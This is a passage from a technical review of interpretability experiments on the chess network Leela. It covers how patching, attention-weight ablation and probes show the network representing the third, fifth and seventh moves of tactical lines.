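where *t*₁ and *t*₃ are the target squares of the first and third moves, the vectors *h* come from the residual stream after layer 11, and *W<sub>Q</sub>* and *W<sub>K</sub>* are the head's learned query and key matrices. (The paper attaches the two matrix labels the other way round, which makes no difference to the probe.) If L12H12 finds h4 by matching its vector against the one on g6, a probe that does the same kind of matching should be able to find h4 too.

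Leela's training did not require L12H12 to identify the third move, so Jenner and colleagues trained new matrices to replace *W<sub>K</sub>* and *W<sub>Q</sub>* rather than using the head's own score as the prediction. These matrices are the *U* and *V* of the probe's formula. The second probe, which finds the source square, receives the true target square during training and the first probe's prediction during testing.

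The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy in finding the third move's target square rose through most of the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 15%, far above the 1.6% expected from guessing. This is presumably because even a random network preserves some information about where the pieces stand and which squares they can reach.

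The peak accuracy is hard to interpret because L12H12 has already copied information from h4 to g6 by the end of layer 12. The probe reads both squares, so some of its accuracy may come from the copy on g6. The probes for earlier layers are a better test of what the network stores on h4 itself.

There is also little evidence that the network uses the particular directions the probe found. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the network's state often spoils its play, but that random changes do similar damage. The team had no result in which adding a probe's vector made Leela choose a different move. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, such edits changed the predicted moves in the expected way. The evidence that Leela uses the third move comes from the patching and ablation experiments.

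### Puzzles without a capture on the first square

Jenner and colleagues repeated every experiment on the 17% of puzzles in which the first two moves land on different squares. The effects were generally much weaker, but the overall pattern held for residual-stream patching, the piece-movement heads and the probe.

L12H12 was the exception, because on this subset zeroing the weight from the third move's target to the first move's target did less damage than zeroing the other 4,095 weights. Those other weights also mattered more here than in the full set, so the head may have a different function in these puzzles. The researchers checked whether it sends the third move's information to the second move's target instead, but that effect was even smaller.

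The clearest result about L12H12 may therefore be about sacrifices. This makes it hard to tell whether the head treats different distances alike, because longer puzzles often begin with a sacrifice too. A head that responded only to the capture at the start could appear to work the same way at every distance.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Leela solves every puzzle discussed so far. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reported that correct solutions often appear in Leela's middle layers and then disappear. In a 2026 revision with a new title, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on puzzles with these "forgotten" solutions.

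The researchers used the logit lens to see which move the network would choose if it stopped early. For each layer, they set the outputs of all later layers to zero and let the policy output score the moves from what was left. They then had the resulting players compete. The rating rose only from 993 after layer 5 to 1,117 after layer 11, then jumped to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The jump begins in the layer where L12H12 passes on information about the third move, though much else happens in those layers.

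In a forgotten puzzle, the correct first move ranks top after some intermediate layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles under the same filter. They describe that filter with the same thresholds as Cruz, so the published code may differ from the 2024 paper. They also required Leela to find the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played.

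In one example, the winning move is a rook sacrifice on g4. Leela gives this move a probability of 88% after layer 10 and 61% after layer 13, but only 12% in its final output, where two rook moves that keep the material rank above it. Yet for the position after the sacrifice, Leela's value output gives a 97.9% chance of winning.

A correct move in the middle layers could be an accident. About three quarters of the solutions to forgotten puzzles are checks, a similar share are captures, and early layers tend to favour captures anyway. The researchers therefore repeated all three kinds of experiment from 2024:

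- Patching again showed a large effect on the third move's target square in the middle and late layers. Their measure takes the largest effect among the targets of the third move and all later moves in the line, so it can't separate the distances.
- Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the forgotten puzzles, as it had in the solved ones. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, it did more damage than zeroing the other 4,095 weights.
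- Bilinear probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so these puzzles are probably harder to read in general.

The patching and ablation effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the correct move's lower starting probability, which has less room to fall. But log odds have no lower limit, so the mechanism may also be a little weaker in these puzzles.

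They also tested whether the middle-layer solution depends on the third move. They selected 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13, the second-to-last layer. Then they removed attention weights and checked the move's rank after layer 13 again.

| Weights set to zero | Correct move loses top rank | Log odds fall by more than 1 |
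|---|---|---|
| L12H12, third move's target to first | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| L12H12, all other 4,095 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| L12H12, largest other weight | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| L12H12 and L13H3, third move's target to first | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| L12H12 and L13H3, largest other weight in each | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The correct move often ranks first by only a small margin, with a median probability of 39%, which explains why even the controls sometimes displace it from first place. The large gap between the single weight and the controls shows that the third move helps the correct move rank first in many of these puzzles. L13H3 partly compensates for the loss of L12H12, and there may be other routes, so the true share could be higher than 44.4%.

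The third-move mechanism can therefore work, and produce the right answer for a while, without determining Leela's move. A probe that reads a future move is evidence of what the network has computed, but a poor guide to how the network will use it. Conversely, if disturbing the network's representation of the fifth or seventh move barely changes the output, that representation may be weak, or it may be clear but outweighed by other considerations.

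Much of the override happens at the very end. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step. Only the final feed-forward step remains, and it processes each square separately, so the override in these puzzles must depend on information already present at the squares involved.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe moves. To measure this preference, they used the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, which scores features such as king safety and threats. On ordinary positions, they calculated how the moves favoured by each layer would change these scores. Late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attacking. They then found the direction in layer 13's state that strengthens the preference for reducing threats,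 and shifted the state in the opposite direction. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This supports their explanation but doesn't prove that the push only uncovered a solution from the middle layers. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. In all, it gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, so making Leela more aggressive should help even where look-ahead has found nothing.

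The training objective doesn't seem to cause the problem. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. But such positions are rare in ordinary games, where giving up a piece usually just loses it. A preference for safety that helps Leela in most games can therefore make it miss winning sacrifices in puzzles.

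## The third, fifth and seventh moves compared square by square

If Leela reuses its third-move mechanism in longer lines, the squares where the fifth and seventh moves land should also matter in the middle layers. Cruz patched those squares one at a time, as Jenner and colleagues had done for the third move. Patching the fifth move's square had a large effect in some kinds of puzzle and hardly any in others. The claim that Leela handles the third, fifth and seventh moves similarly rests largely on the finding that much the same kinds of puzzle give large and small effects for all three moves.

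### Sorting puzzles by where the moves land

Cruz's labels number the landing squares in order of first use. In set 112, the opponent immediately captures the piece the player just moved, which doesn't happen in set 123. In set 122, the opponent's reply lands on square 2 and the player captures the piece there. Set 111 is a run of captures on one square, so patching that square can't separate the first move from the third. The remaining possibility, 121, rarely occurs because the player's own piece is still on square 1.

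Longer labels work the same way. In set 11223, the opponent captures the player's piece on square 1, the player moves to square 2, the opponent captures there too, and the fifth move lands on square 3. In set 1123456, the opponent captures on square 1, and each of the remaining five moves lands on a new square.

To compare distances, Cruz takes three consecutive moves, by the player, the opponent and the player again, and replaces the digits with letters. Different letters stand for different squares, and C is always the square of the player's later move.

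| Set | Moves 1-2-3 | Moves 3-4-5 | Moves 5-6-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | ACC | | |
| 123 | ABC | | |
| 112 | AAC | | |
| 11233 | AAC | ACC | |
| 11234 | AAC | ABC | |
| 11223 | AAC | AAC | |
| 1123456 | AAC | ABC | ABC |

Five moves allow 52 labels in principle, and seven allow 877. The rules of chess exclude many of these, but many of the remaining labels still have few puzzles, and Cruz analyses only sets with more than 50. The five-move sets are also smaller than one might expect from the total of about 22,000 three-move and five-move puzzles. Jenner and colleagues note that a line typically contains only two moves by the player, so most of these puzzles have three moves.

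Cruz analyses puzzles of different lengths separately, so a puzzle in set 11234 no longer counts towards set 112 as well, as it did in the 2024 averages. In the seven-move puzzles, the seventh move always lands on a square that none of the player's earlier moves used, so patching that square disturbs only one of the player's moves. Some five-move sets don't meet this condition. In set 11231, for example, the fifth move returns to the first move's square, so patching can't isolate its effect.

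The labels ignore the squares where pieces start. To justify this, Cruz split set 112 by starting square, for instance separating out puzzles in which the third move lands on the square the first piece left. Patching the starting squares had little effect in any subset. This check covered only three-move puzzles, so ignoring starting squares in longer lines is a reasonable extrapolation.

### How the effect depends on the pattern

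Cruz hypothesizes that the damage from patching square C depends on the pattern of the three moves. It should be smallest for ACC, where the opponent moves to C and the player captures the piece there. It should be larger for ABC, where all three squares differ, and largest for AAC, where the opponent captures the player's piece on the square it has just reached and the player then moves elsewhere.

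The five-move sets that begin with 112 follow the same pattern for the first three moves and differ only in the last two. Patching the fifth move's square has almost no effect in set 11233 (ACC), a moderate effect in 11234 (ABC) and a strong effect in 11223 (AAC). The table lists this and Cruz's other comparisons for the last move of a line.

| Patched move | ACC | ABC | AAC | Order of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
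| Third | 122 | 123 | 112 | ACC < ABC < AAC |
| Fifth | 11233 | 11234 | 11223 | ACC < ABC < AAC |
| Fifth | 12344 | 12345 | 12334 | ACC < ABC < AAC |
| Fifth | 11122 | 11123 | 11112 | ACC < ABC < AAC |
| Seventh | 1123344 | 1123345 | 1123334 | ACC < ABC ≈ AAC |
| Seventh | 1123455 | 1123456 | 1123445 | ACC < ABC ≈ AAC |

The order at the third move recurs in all three groups of five-move sets. The group beginning with 111 is a questionable test, because its first and third moves land on the same square, and Cruz generally excludes sets in which two of the player's moves do that. Three sets can come in six orders, so the other two groups would both match the third-move order by luck about once in 36 times. Cruz formed the hypothesis from the same results, so the agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than those odds imply, but it is probably more than noise.

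At the seventh move, ACC is still the weakest pattern, but ABC and AAC are about equal. This is true only when the sets being compared begin with the same moves. Cruz concludes that the hypothesis "holds somewhat" here.

It is hard to tell how large the differences are. Cruz gives nearly all of these results as plots, with one curve per square across the layers, and ranks the sets in the text without giving the size of each effect. The shaded bands in the main plots show how much individual puzzles vary, not how uncertain the average is. If the log odds reductions in two sets of 50 puzzles each had a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 0.3, so a gap of up to about 0.6 could easily be chance. The larger sets will be more reliable, but a "near-tie" between small sets could hide a real difference, and a ranking based on a small gap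 could be due to chance.

### Moves in the middle of a line

Every comparison in the table concerns the last move of its line, which is often the move that gives mate or wins material. The third move of a five-move puzzle is as far ahead as the third move of a three-move puzzle, but it isn't the last. Cruz also compares moves like this, and the results are less consistent.

In longer lines, patching the third move's square has a larger effect for AAC than for ABC in four comparisons. For example, it does more damage in 11234 than in 12345. For the fifth move in seven-move lines, the predicted order holds in three of four comparisons, and the fourth, between 1123345 and 1123456, is nearly a tie.

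Only the comparison of the third move in sets 12223 (ACC), 12334 (ABC) and 11223 (AAC) covers all three patterns, and the three effects are roughly equal. In each set, the opponent captures on the third move's square and the fifth move lands elsewhere, which is when the fifth move's own effect should be strongest. Perhaps the third move's pattern matters less when so much depends on the fifth.

The similarity across distances is therefore clearest in how the network treats the final move. A mechanism that responded to the last move of a combination, however far ahead it was, would produce the main results without treating all future moves alike. To distinguish such a mechanism from one that does treat them alike, a researcher would need more comparisons that hold the patched move's distance and pattern fixed and vary whether the line continues after it.

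### The weak effect of the seventh move

In set 1123456, patching the seventh move's square has a small effect that Cruz considers too large to ignore. The effect varies considerably across the other seven-move sets but is small in most of them. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is probably near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The seventh move is also much harder to decode with probes than the nearer moves.

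The conclusion is plausible, but the seven-move puzzles are a weak test of it. Their looser filter lets in lines that Leela may not predict, and on some of the altered boards the line may fail well before the seventh move.

Both problems could be reduced with the existing puzzles. A researcher could keep only the lines in which Leela finds each later move, for both sides, when it reaches that position, and only the alterations that leave the line intact until the seventh move. If the effect were still faint, a limit on look-ahead would be the natural explanation. But the sample might become too small, since even the full set has only about 2,200 puzzles. Cruz tested no lines longer than seven moves, so the evidence for a limit is that the effect fades, and no distance has been found at which it disappears.

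### The opponent's moves

Cruz found no puzzle set in which the opponent's second or fourth move had a significant direct effect when no other move landed on the same square. In sets such as 112, the first and second moves share a square, so patching can't separate their effects. This extends the 2024 result for the second move to longer lines. Probes can still find the squares of the opponent's moves, so the network does hold some information about them.

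In the ACC puzzles, the opponent's piece lands on square C and the player captures it there, so information about either move could be stored on that square. If the network relied heavily on both, patching C should be especially damaging, but these puzzles show the smallest effect, which is a further hint that it does not.

The longer lines are weak evidence against one of the explanations from 2024, that the opponent's reply is too obvious to matter. The seven-move set doesn't require an obvious reply, yet Cruz reports no effect from a separate second or fourth move there either. But replies in tactical puzzles tend to be forced, so the explanation could still be right.

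If Leela marked every important square in the same way and used all the marks alike, the opponent's squares should have shown up in the patching. They didn't, so whatever the third and fifth moves have in common seems to involve the player's own moves, at least in how the network uses the information.

### Whether the same order means the same mechanism

In the paper's main text, Cruz hypothesises that Leela "may be using similar mechanisms" for the third, fifth and seventh moves. The abstract, which Cruz kept in the published version, presents the similarity as demonstrated. The patching results support the more cautious wording in the main text.

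One shared mechanism would explain the order. Part of the network might detect a square where the opponent captures the player's piece, and connect it to the player's next landing square. If this part worked the same way wherever the three moves fell in a line, AAC would produce a strong effect at each distance. The weaker results at the seventh move could then come from noisier information about positions further ahead.

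Separate mechanisms could produce the same order, because the tactics are similar at every distance. In an AAC pattern, the player has usually sacrificed a piece on A, and the sacrifice succeeds only if the move to C works. Without information about C, the network would treat the first move as a blunder. In an ACC pattern, the player is capturing a piece that has just arrived on C, and may have other good moves if the capture fails. Training would therefore make even unrelated mechanisms rely more on C in AAC puzzles than in ACC puzzles.

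The choice of altered boards might also contribute. In an AAC puzzle, which involves a sacrifice, an alteration can make the first move bad, with little effect on the weak network's output, by making the final move to C fail. In an ACC puzzle, the alteration may more often defeat something else, such as the threat that forced the opponent's piece to C. The vectors on C would then differ more between the two boards in AAC puzzles, and patching them would do more damage, even if the network used C equally in both patterns. Sorting the puzzles by which move the alteration defeats would show how much of the order comes from this.

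In a separate experiment, Cruz selected 609 puzzles from about four million on Lichess. In each, Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and the two moves led to different third moves. None of the recorded best lines ended in mate. Patching the square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Some of this increase is automatic, because the probabilities have to add up to one, but general disruption wouldn't consistently favour the other move. The information on the square therefore seems to support a particular first move, so patching can show more than how much a square matters.

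Cruz ran this experiment only on three-move lines, and the four groups in the plots contain 36 to 111 puzzles each. Running it on longer lines could show whether the fifth move's square also supports one first move over another. If it does, the two squares have more similar roles, though the network might still store the moves along different directions.

Work on a newer Leela network gives reason to expect something messier than either one mechanism or a separate one for each distance. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits BT4's computations into many small units called features, only a few of which are active on any one square. In one position, White's queen can give mate by capturing on h7, because a bishop on d3 protects that square. The researchers found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry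 information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7.

Blocking that transfer in all three features lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.75% to 23.35%. A much stronger push against the same features lowered it to 0.7%, though that push goes beyond removing the features and may also have disturbed other things. Lin and colleagues take these results as a sign that the network spreads similar functions over several layers. If one fact about the present board can travel by several routes, information about a future move probably can too. The third and fifth moves might then share only some routes, and whole-square patching could still show similar curves for both.

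Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 features that most influenced each of Leela's top two first moves. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. It averaged 7%, or about 13 shared features out of 100, while features picked at random had an overlap of 0.17%. When both moves started from the same square, the overlap rose to 13.7%. These figures compare alternative first moves, so they don't measure how much moves at different distances share, but the same count would be informative for the third move's square in set 112 and the fifth move's square in set 11223.

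Patching a whole square can't provide that count, because it replaces all 768 numbers at once. A researcher could get closer by recording how the vector on a fifth-move square changes between the original and altered boards, then adding the same change to a third-move square in another puzzle with the same type of piece and the same pattern. If this damaged the first move about as much as the third move's own change did, and an equally large change from an unrelated square did not, the two moves would probably share directions that the network uses.

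## Attention heads that carry information from later moves to the first

Zeroing a single attention weight can show which part of the network reads a square, which patching the whole square can't. Jenner and colleagues used this method to trace information from the third move to the first through the attention head L12H12. Cruz later applied it to longer lines and found that the same head also links the fifth and seventh moves to the first. This is the most direct evidence from any experiment on Leela that one component serves moves at different distances.

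### Four routes through L12H12

Cruz zeroed the weights in L12H12 between pairs of target squares from each line and measured the damage to the correct first move. In the table, V, W, X and Y stand for any digit, so 112XY covers every five-move set that begins with 112.

| Route | Sets with a clear effect | Sets with a weaker effect |
|---|---|---|
| Third to first | 112, 112XY, 112VWXY | 123XY, and 11223 among the 112XY sets |
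| Fifth to first | 11223, 11112, 11112XY | 11234, 11234XY |
| Fifth to third | 11223, 12223 | |
| Seventh to first | | 1123334, 1111234, 1123456 |

The effect sizes appear only in plots. Cruz calls the seventh-move effect small but not negligible, which fits the weak effect of patching the seventh move's square.

The weight from the fifth move's square matters in only some sets, and Cruz could partly predict which. This is interesting because any head can connect any two squares. Cruz didn't run the stricter test of also zeroing the weights from decoy squares.

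### A pattern of squares or a move number

Cruz explains the routes with the same three-move patterns that predicted the patching results. In AAC patterns, L12H12 carries information from C to A, or to the first move's square. It does so less in ABC patterns and not at all in ACC patterns, wherever the three moves fall in the line. If the pattern occurs more than once in a line, the later occurrence often takes precedence.

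Set 11223 contains the AAC pattern twice. In an invented example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black takes it, White sacrifices a rook on h8, Black takes it, and White's queen mates on h4. Moves 1 to 3 land on g6, g6 and h8, so the head should carry information from h8 to g6. Moves 3 to 5 land on h8, h8 and h4, so it should also carry information from h4, either to h8 or directly to g6. If the later occurrence of the pattern takes precedence, the routes from h4 should matter most.

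The ablation results are consistent with this. In set 11223, the weights from the fifth move's square to the first and third moves' squares both matter, while the weight from the third move's square to the first's matters less than in any other set that begins with 112.

Two other sets have the same pattern in their first three moves. In 11233, the fifth move captures a piece that has just arrived (ACC), and L12H12 mostly carries information from the third move to the first. In 11234, the last two moves land on new squares (ABC), and the head carries information from the third move and some from the fifth. The third move is equally far ahead in all three sets, so a head that simply carried information from the third move should do so equally in each. The line in 11233 continues for two moves after the third, which is evidence against the idea that L12H12 carries information only from the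 last move of a combination.

The normalization of attention weights may partly explain this precedence. For each receiving square, a head's weights add up to 1, so the more weight g6 places on h4, the fifth move's square, the less remains for h8, the third move's square. This would explain why the two moves compete, but not why the fifth tends to win.

### Why the direct route matters

L12H12 can't use the fifth move to judge the third and then the third to judge the first, as a person working backwards from the mate might. All the heads in a layer read the squares as the previous layer left them, and their output reaches the squares only afterwards. Information that L12H12 moves from h4 to h8 is therefore not available on h8 until layer 13, too late for the same head to pass it on to g6. This follows from the architecture and isn't a point that Cruz makes. So the direct weight from the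 fifth move's square to the first's is the one to look at when asking whether L12H12 itself carries information from the fifth move to the first.

The route from the fifth move to the third is harder to interpret. Leela scores a move from the vectors on its start and end squares, so another head in layer 13 or 14 would normally have to carry information left on h8 to g6. L13H3 is a candidate because it carries information from the third move's square to the first's. A researcher could test for this relay by zeroing the fifth-to-third weight in L12H12 and the third-to-first weight in L13H3, separately and together. If the two heads form a chain, zeroing both weights should do little more damage than zeroing the one in L13H3 alone.

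There may be no relay. In the example, White could also play the rook to h8 on the first move. Removing information from h8 could change the score of that move, which would change the odds of the correct move without any information moving to g6.

A head in layer 11 or earlier could also move information about the fifth move to the third move's square, and L12H12 could then carry it to the first move's square along with information about the third move. Zeroing the third-to-first weight in a long line may therefore remove information about both moves, so the ablation identifies the two squares but doesn't show what information passed between them.

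### Puzzle sets that break the pattern

Cruz reports several sets in which L12H12 doesn't behave as the hypothesis predicts:

- Set 12334 has the ABC pattern in its first three moves and AAC in its last three. The head should mainly carry information from the fifth move, to either the third or the first. It mainly carries information from the third to the first.
- Set 12344 also begins with ABC, so there should be some effect from the third move to the first. There is none, and Cruz writes that the head "seems to be doing something else entirely".
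- Seven-move sets that begin with 123 should show the same third-to-first effect. None of them does.
- In sets 1112345 and 1234567, the head seems to move information between squares that Cruz could not identify.

All the exceptions except 1112345 begin with 123, which means that the opponent doesn't capture the piece that has just moved. Every set with a direct route from the fifth or seventh move to the first begins with 11, which means that the opponent does capture it. This suggests a simpler description that Cruz doesn't propose. When the opponent replies to the first move by capturing on its square, L12H12 may bring that square information about the later move that justifies the loss. This would also fit the 2024 result that the third-to-first weight matters much less in puzzles without such a capture.

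Under this description, the head would still work across several distances, but it would respond to the capture at the start of the line rather than to a pattern that can begin at any of the player's moves. Sets 12223 and 12334 can help distinguish the two accounts, because neither opens with a capture of this kind and both have the AAC pattern at moves 3 to 5. The head links the fifth move to the third in 12223, as the shifting pattern predicts, but not in 12334. Even the result in 12223 is only modest support for the shifting pattern, since patching the whole output of L12H12 has hardly any effect there.

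The puzzle filter favours sacrifices, so the sets that begin with 123 are also fairly small, and some of the exceptions may be noise. The evidence that L12H12 works at more than one distance is considerably stronger than the evidence for the exact pattern that activates it.

### From a shared head to a shared direction

L12H12 might also help determine whether the network stores the third and fifth moves along the same direction. Each attention weight depends on how well the vectors on the two squares match and on smolgen's contribution. Jenner and colleagues report that the match alone is enough to identify the third move's target square.

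If the same were true of the fifth move, that would be evidence that the third and fifth moves share a direction as well as a head. Within a single puzzle, the first move's square supplies one query vector, which picks out one direction in the vectors of all the other squares. The third and fifth moves' squares could both score highly only if their vectors both extended along this direction. If smolgen supplied the weight for the fifth move instead, the two squares wouldn't need to have anything in common.

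Cruz's ablations remove the combined weight, so they can't distinguish these possibilities. A researcher could calculate the two parts separately in puzzles from set 11234, where both routes have an effect. They would need to check that both squares score highly in the same puzzles, because an average over the set could mix puzzles that use only the third move with puzzles that use only the fifth.

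L12H12 might use different parts of its output for the third and fifth moves. One attention head can combine several functions, which is why Lin and colleagues split the heads of the newer BT4 network into many smaller units. Comparing the vectors that L12H12 adds to the first move's square in the two cases would show how much they overlap.

### Other heads and the role of checkmate

When Cruz patched the output of each head in turn, different heads stood out in different puzzle sets, so this is not a simple case of reusing L12H12. Among three-move puzzles, the largest effect was for L12H12 in set 112, where patching reduced the log odds by 0.73, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to about a third. In set 111, the main effects came from L11H10 and L11H13. No head stood out in sets 122 and 123.

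Cruz then zeroed single weights in the four heads with the largest patching effects after L12H12.

| Head | Five-move sets that respond to patching | Result of zeroing single weights | Effect of checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L12H12 | 11223, 11233, 11234 | Routes from the third, fifth and seventh moves | Matters more with mate |
| L12H17 | 11222, 12223, also 11234 | Almost entirely third to first | Matters more without mate |
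| L13H3 | 11223, 11233, 11234, less strongly | Third to first, with a smaller effect | Not reported |
| L11H10, L11H13 | 11111, 11112 | Very little effect | Not reported |

No single head has a strong effect on some sets, such as 12233 and 12234. Look-ahead on these sets may involve many heads at once, or parts of the network other than attention.

L12H17 comes closest to specializing in one distance between moves. It carries information almost only from the third move to the first, and it matters only in lines that continue beyond the third move. Cruz associates it with sets that begin with 112 and whose fourth and fifth moves land on different squares. It matters most when the fifth move returns to the first move's square (11231), where Leela relies on it more than on L12H12. This description is incomplete, because patching the head also strongly affects 11222 and 12223, which don't fit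 it.

A fully time-specific arrangement would also need a head that carries information from the fifth move but not the third, and none of the five heads does this. L13H3 appears in lines such as 11223 and 11233, where the opponent captures on the square of the third move or the player captures on the square of the fourth, and it also carries information from the third move.

It is unclear why patching L11H10 and L11H13 matters when zeroing their weights between target squares barely does. One possible reason is that the sets involved, such as 111 and 11111, consist of captures on a single square. In set 111, the third-to-first weight therefore connects a square to itself. Whether a series of captures works depends on how many pieces attack and defend the square, and information about those pieces may come from the squares they stand on. Patching a head's whole output would disturb this information,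 while zeroing only the weights between target squares would leave it intact.

Cruz also split the puzzle sets by whether the line ends in checkmate. In set 112, the third-to-first weight in L12H12 matters much more when the third move gives mate than when it doesn't, although the distance and the pattern of squares are the same. In the five-move sets, L12H12 also tends to matter more with mate, but L12H17 tends to matter less. This difference suggests that Leela processes the two kinds of position partly through different heads, rather than mate simply making all look-ahead more important.

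This split could distort comparisons between sets. For example, if lines in 11223 end in mate more often than lines in 12334, L12H12 may matter more in 11223 because of the mates rather than the squares. Comparing the routes separately in mating and non-mating lines would remove this difference, but some of the groups would probably be too small to be useful.

Sandmann and colleagues tested the four additional heads on their forgotten puzzles, in which a middle layer finds the right move but the final output doesn't. For each head, they compared the effect of the third-to-first weight with that of the other 4,095, as they had for L12H12. L12H17 and L13H3 behaved much like L12H12, in that the single weight had an outsized effect. L11H10 and L11H13 showed no visible effect.

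This supports Cruz's division between the heads. The result comes from the original version of Leela, so the division doesn't depend on the extra training that made Cruz's version ignore the game's history. But Sandmann and colleagues didn't test the fifth or seventh move, or sort the results by pattern, so they provide no further evidence of reuse across distances.

Their result for L12H17 may be compatible with Cruz's finding that the head hardly matters in three-move puzzles. The forgotten puzzles include longer lines, and only 45.6% of them end in checkmate, so many may be of the kind in which L12H17 is active. Breaking the results down by puzzle length would settle whether the two findings conflict.

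Which heads carry the information depends more on the kind of position than on how far ahead the move is. The same head can carry information from the third, fifth and seventh moves, but third moves that differ only in whether they give mate can depend on different heads. A network can therefore reuse a head across distances without having a single mechanism for all future moves.

### Two candidate lines at once

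The 609 puzzles with two plausible first moves test whether L12H12 can carry information for more than one line in the same position. Cruz required Leela to assign a probability of at least 70% to the second move of each line, and at least 70% to the third. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares, so that each attention weight between two of these squares corresponded to a specific pair of moves.

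In lines with the AAC pattern, L12H12 carried information from each line's third move to that line's first move. The weights that crossed from one line to the other had no significant effect. The head therefore seems to process the two lines in parallel and keep them separate.

The architecture makes it fairly easy for one head to handle two lines at once. The two first moves land on different squares, and each square has its own attention weights that add up to 1, so the lines don't compete for attention. The third and fifth moves of a single line do compete, because both send information to the same square. The experiment used only three-move lines, so it can't show how L12H12 would handle two lines of different lengths. A good test of reuse would be a position in which one first move works because of the third move in its line and the other because of the fifth, since the same head would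 have to carry information from both distances in a single pass.

Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4. They switched off earlier features that supported each of the network's top two moves and measured the change in later ones. In positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move, the average change was 67.1% for later features supporting the same move as those switched off and 1.8% for features supporting the other move. The effect on features supporting the same move was still larger in positions where BT4 had no clear preference. The share of features common to both moves rose from 1.63% in positions with a strong preference to 8.39% in those without one, so most features still supported only one of the two moves.

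The separation is less clear when both lines give mate. Cruz had excluded best lines that ended in mate from the main experiment because Leela seems to behave differently when a quick mate is a likely option. Cruz also noticed that L12H12 tended to favour a mating line even when Leela preferred another move. None of the roughly four million Lichess puzzles seemed to have two first moves that each led to mate on the third move with the 112 pattern, so Cruz constructed a few such positions by hand.

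In one of them, L12H12 linked each line's mating square to the first moves of both lines. Leela initially preferred rook moves to either mating line, and the links were weak. Cruz then altered the position to make those rook moves less attractive. Leela switched to the mating lines, and the links became much stronger.

Cruz also found ten real puzzles in which one first move allowed two different mates on the third move. In the clearest case, both mating squares supported the first move, though L12H12 contributed relatively little. The crossed links come from a few artificial positions of a kind that may never have appeared in Leela's training, so they only hint that L12H12 can combine information from several winning lines.

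## Probes that read later moves from the present board

The attention head L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square to the first move's square, but zeroing its attention weights can't show how the network stores that information. A probe reads the stored vectors directly. Jenner and colleagues used one to identify the third move's target square with 92% accuracy. Cruz then trained probes to find the target squares of other moves in the line, including the opponent's, while the network still received only the present board.

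### Accuracy by layer and distance

Cruz discusses sets 12345 and 1123456 in detail. In set 12345, no two moves share a square, so a probe can't find one move's square just by finding another's. Cruz plots the accuracies as curves but gives no table of values, so the trends are easier to read than the exact numbers.

In set 12345, the probes find both players' moves with high accuracy. Accuracy mostly falls as the moves get further away, but the opponent's fourth move is harder to find than the player's fifth. Accuracy also falls with distance in set 1123456, where the probe for the seventh move does only slightly better than the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

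Probe accuracy rises through most of the network, generally peaks around layer 13 (the second-to-last) and drops sharply in the last layer. Cruz attributes the drop to the output stage, which relies on information about the next move and uses little about later ones. This fits the way Leela scores a move from the vectors on its two squares. Sandmann and colleagues found that the feed-forward updates become extremely large in the last layer, which suggests a further cause. Leela rescales each vector after adding an update, so a very large update shrinks the vector's earlier contents. Some information about later moves may therefore survive the last layer in a weaker form.

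As with the third move, probe accuracy peaks after attention head L12H12 has, in some puzzles, copied information to the first move's square. Accuracy at layer 11 or earlier is therefore better evidence of what the network stores on a later move's own square.

Probes on the random network do noticeably better on the first and second moves than on later ones. Cruz suggests that this may reflect common patterns in chess openings. A simpler explanation is that even a network with random weights preserves some information about the present board, which becomes less useful once four or six moves have changed the position. Part of the decline with distance is therefore unrelated to look-ahead, and the gap between the trained and random networks is a better measure than raw accuracy. The seventh move scores poorly on both measures.

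Some of the seventh-move probe's mistakes may come from the labels, because the looser filter lets in recorded lines that Leela doesn't predict. If Leela's predictions matched the record 85% of the time at each of the last four moves, they would match the whole line in only about half of the puzzles (0.85<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.52). Even a probe that read Leela's predicted line perfectly would then do little better than that.

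Leela's training may also do little to encourage it to store distant moves. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes image and video generators that learn chess and other tasks by drawing moves on a picture of the board. In one pathfinding task, the right first step depends on a single wall somewhere down one of two otherwise identical corridors. A model trained to draw only the first step ignored the wall when it was more than two cells away. With equal training, a model that learned to draw the whole route used the wall up to twelve cells away. Leela's policy also learns to predict only the next move, though its training targets come from a search that looks further ahead. Given this comparison, it is unsurprising if probes find weaker traces of later moves, but the comparison can't show how many moves ahead the traces should end.

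### The opponent's moves

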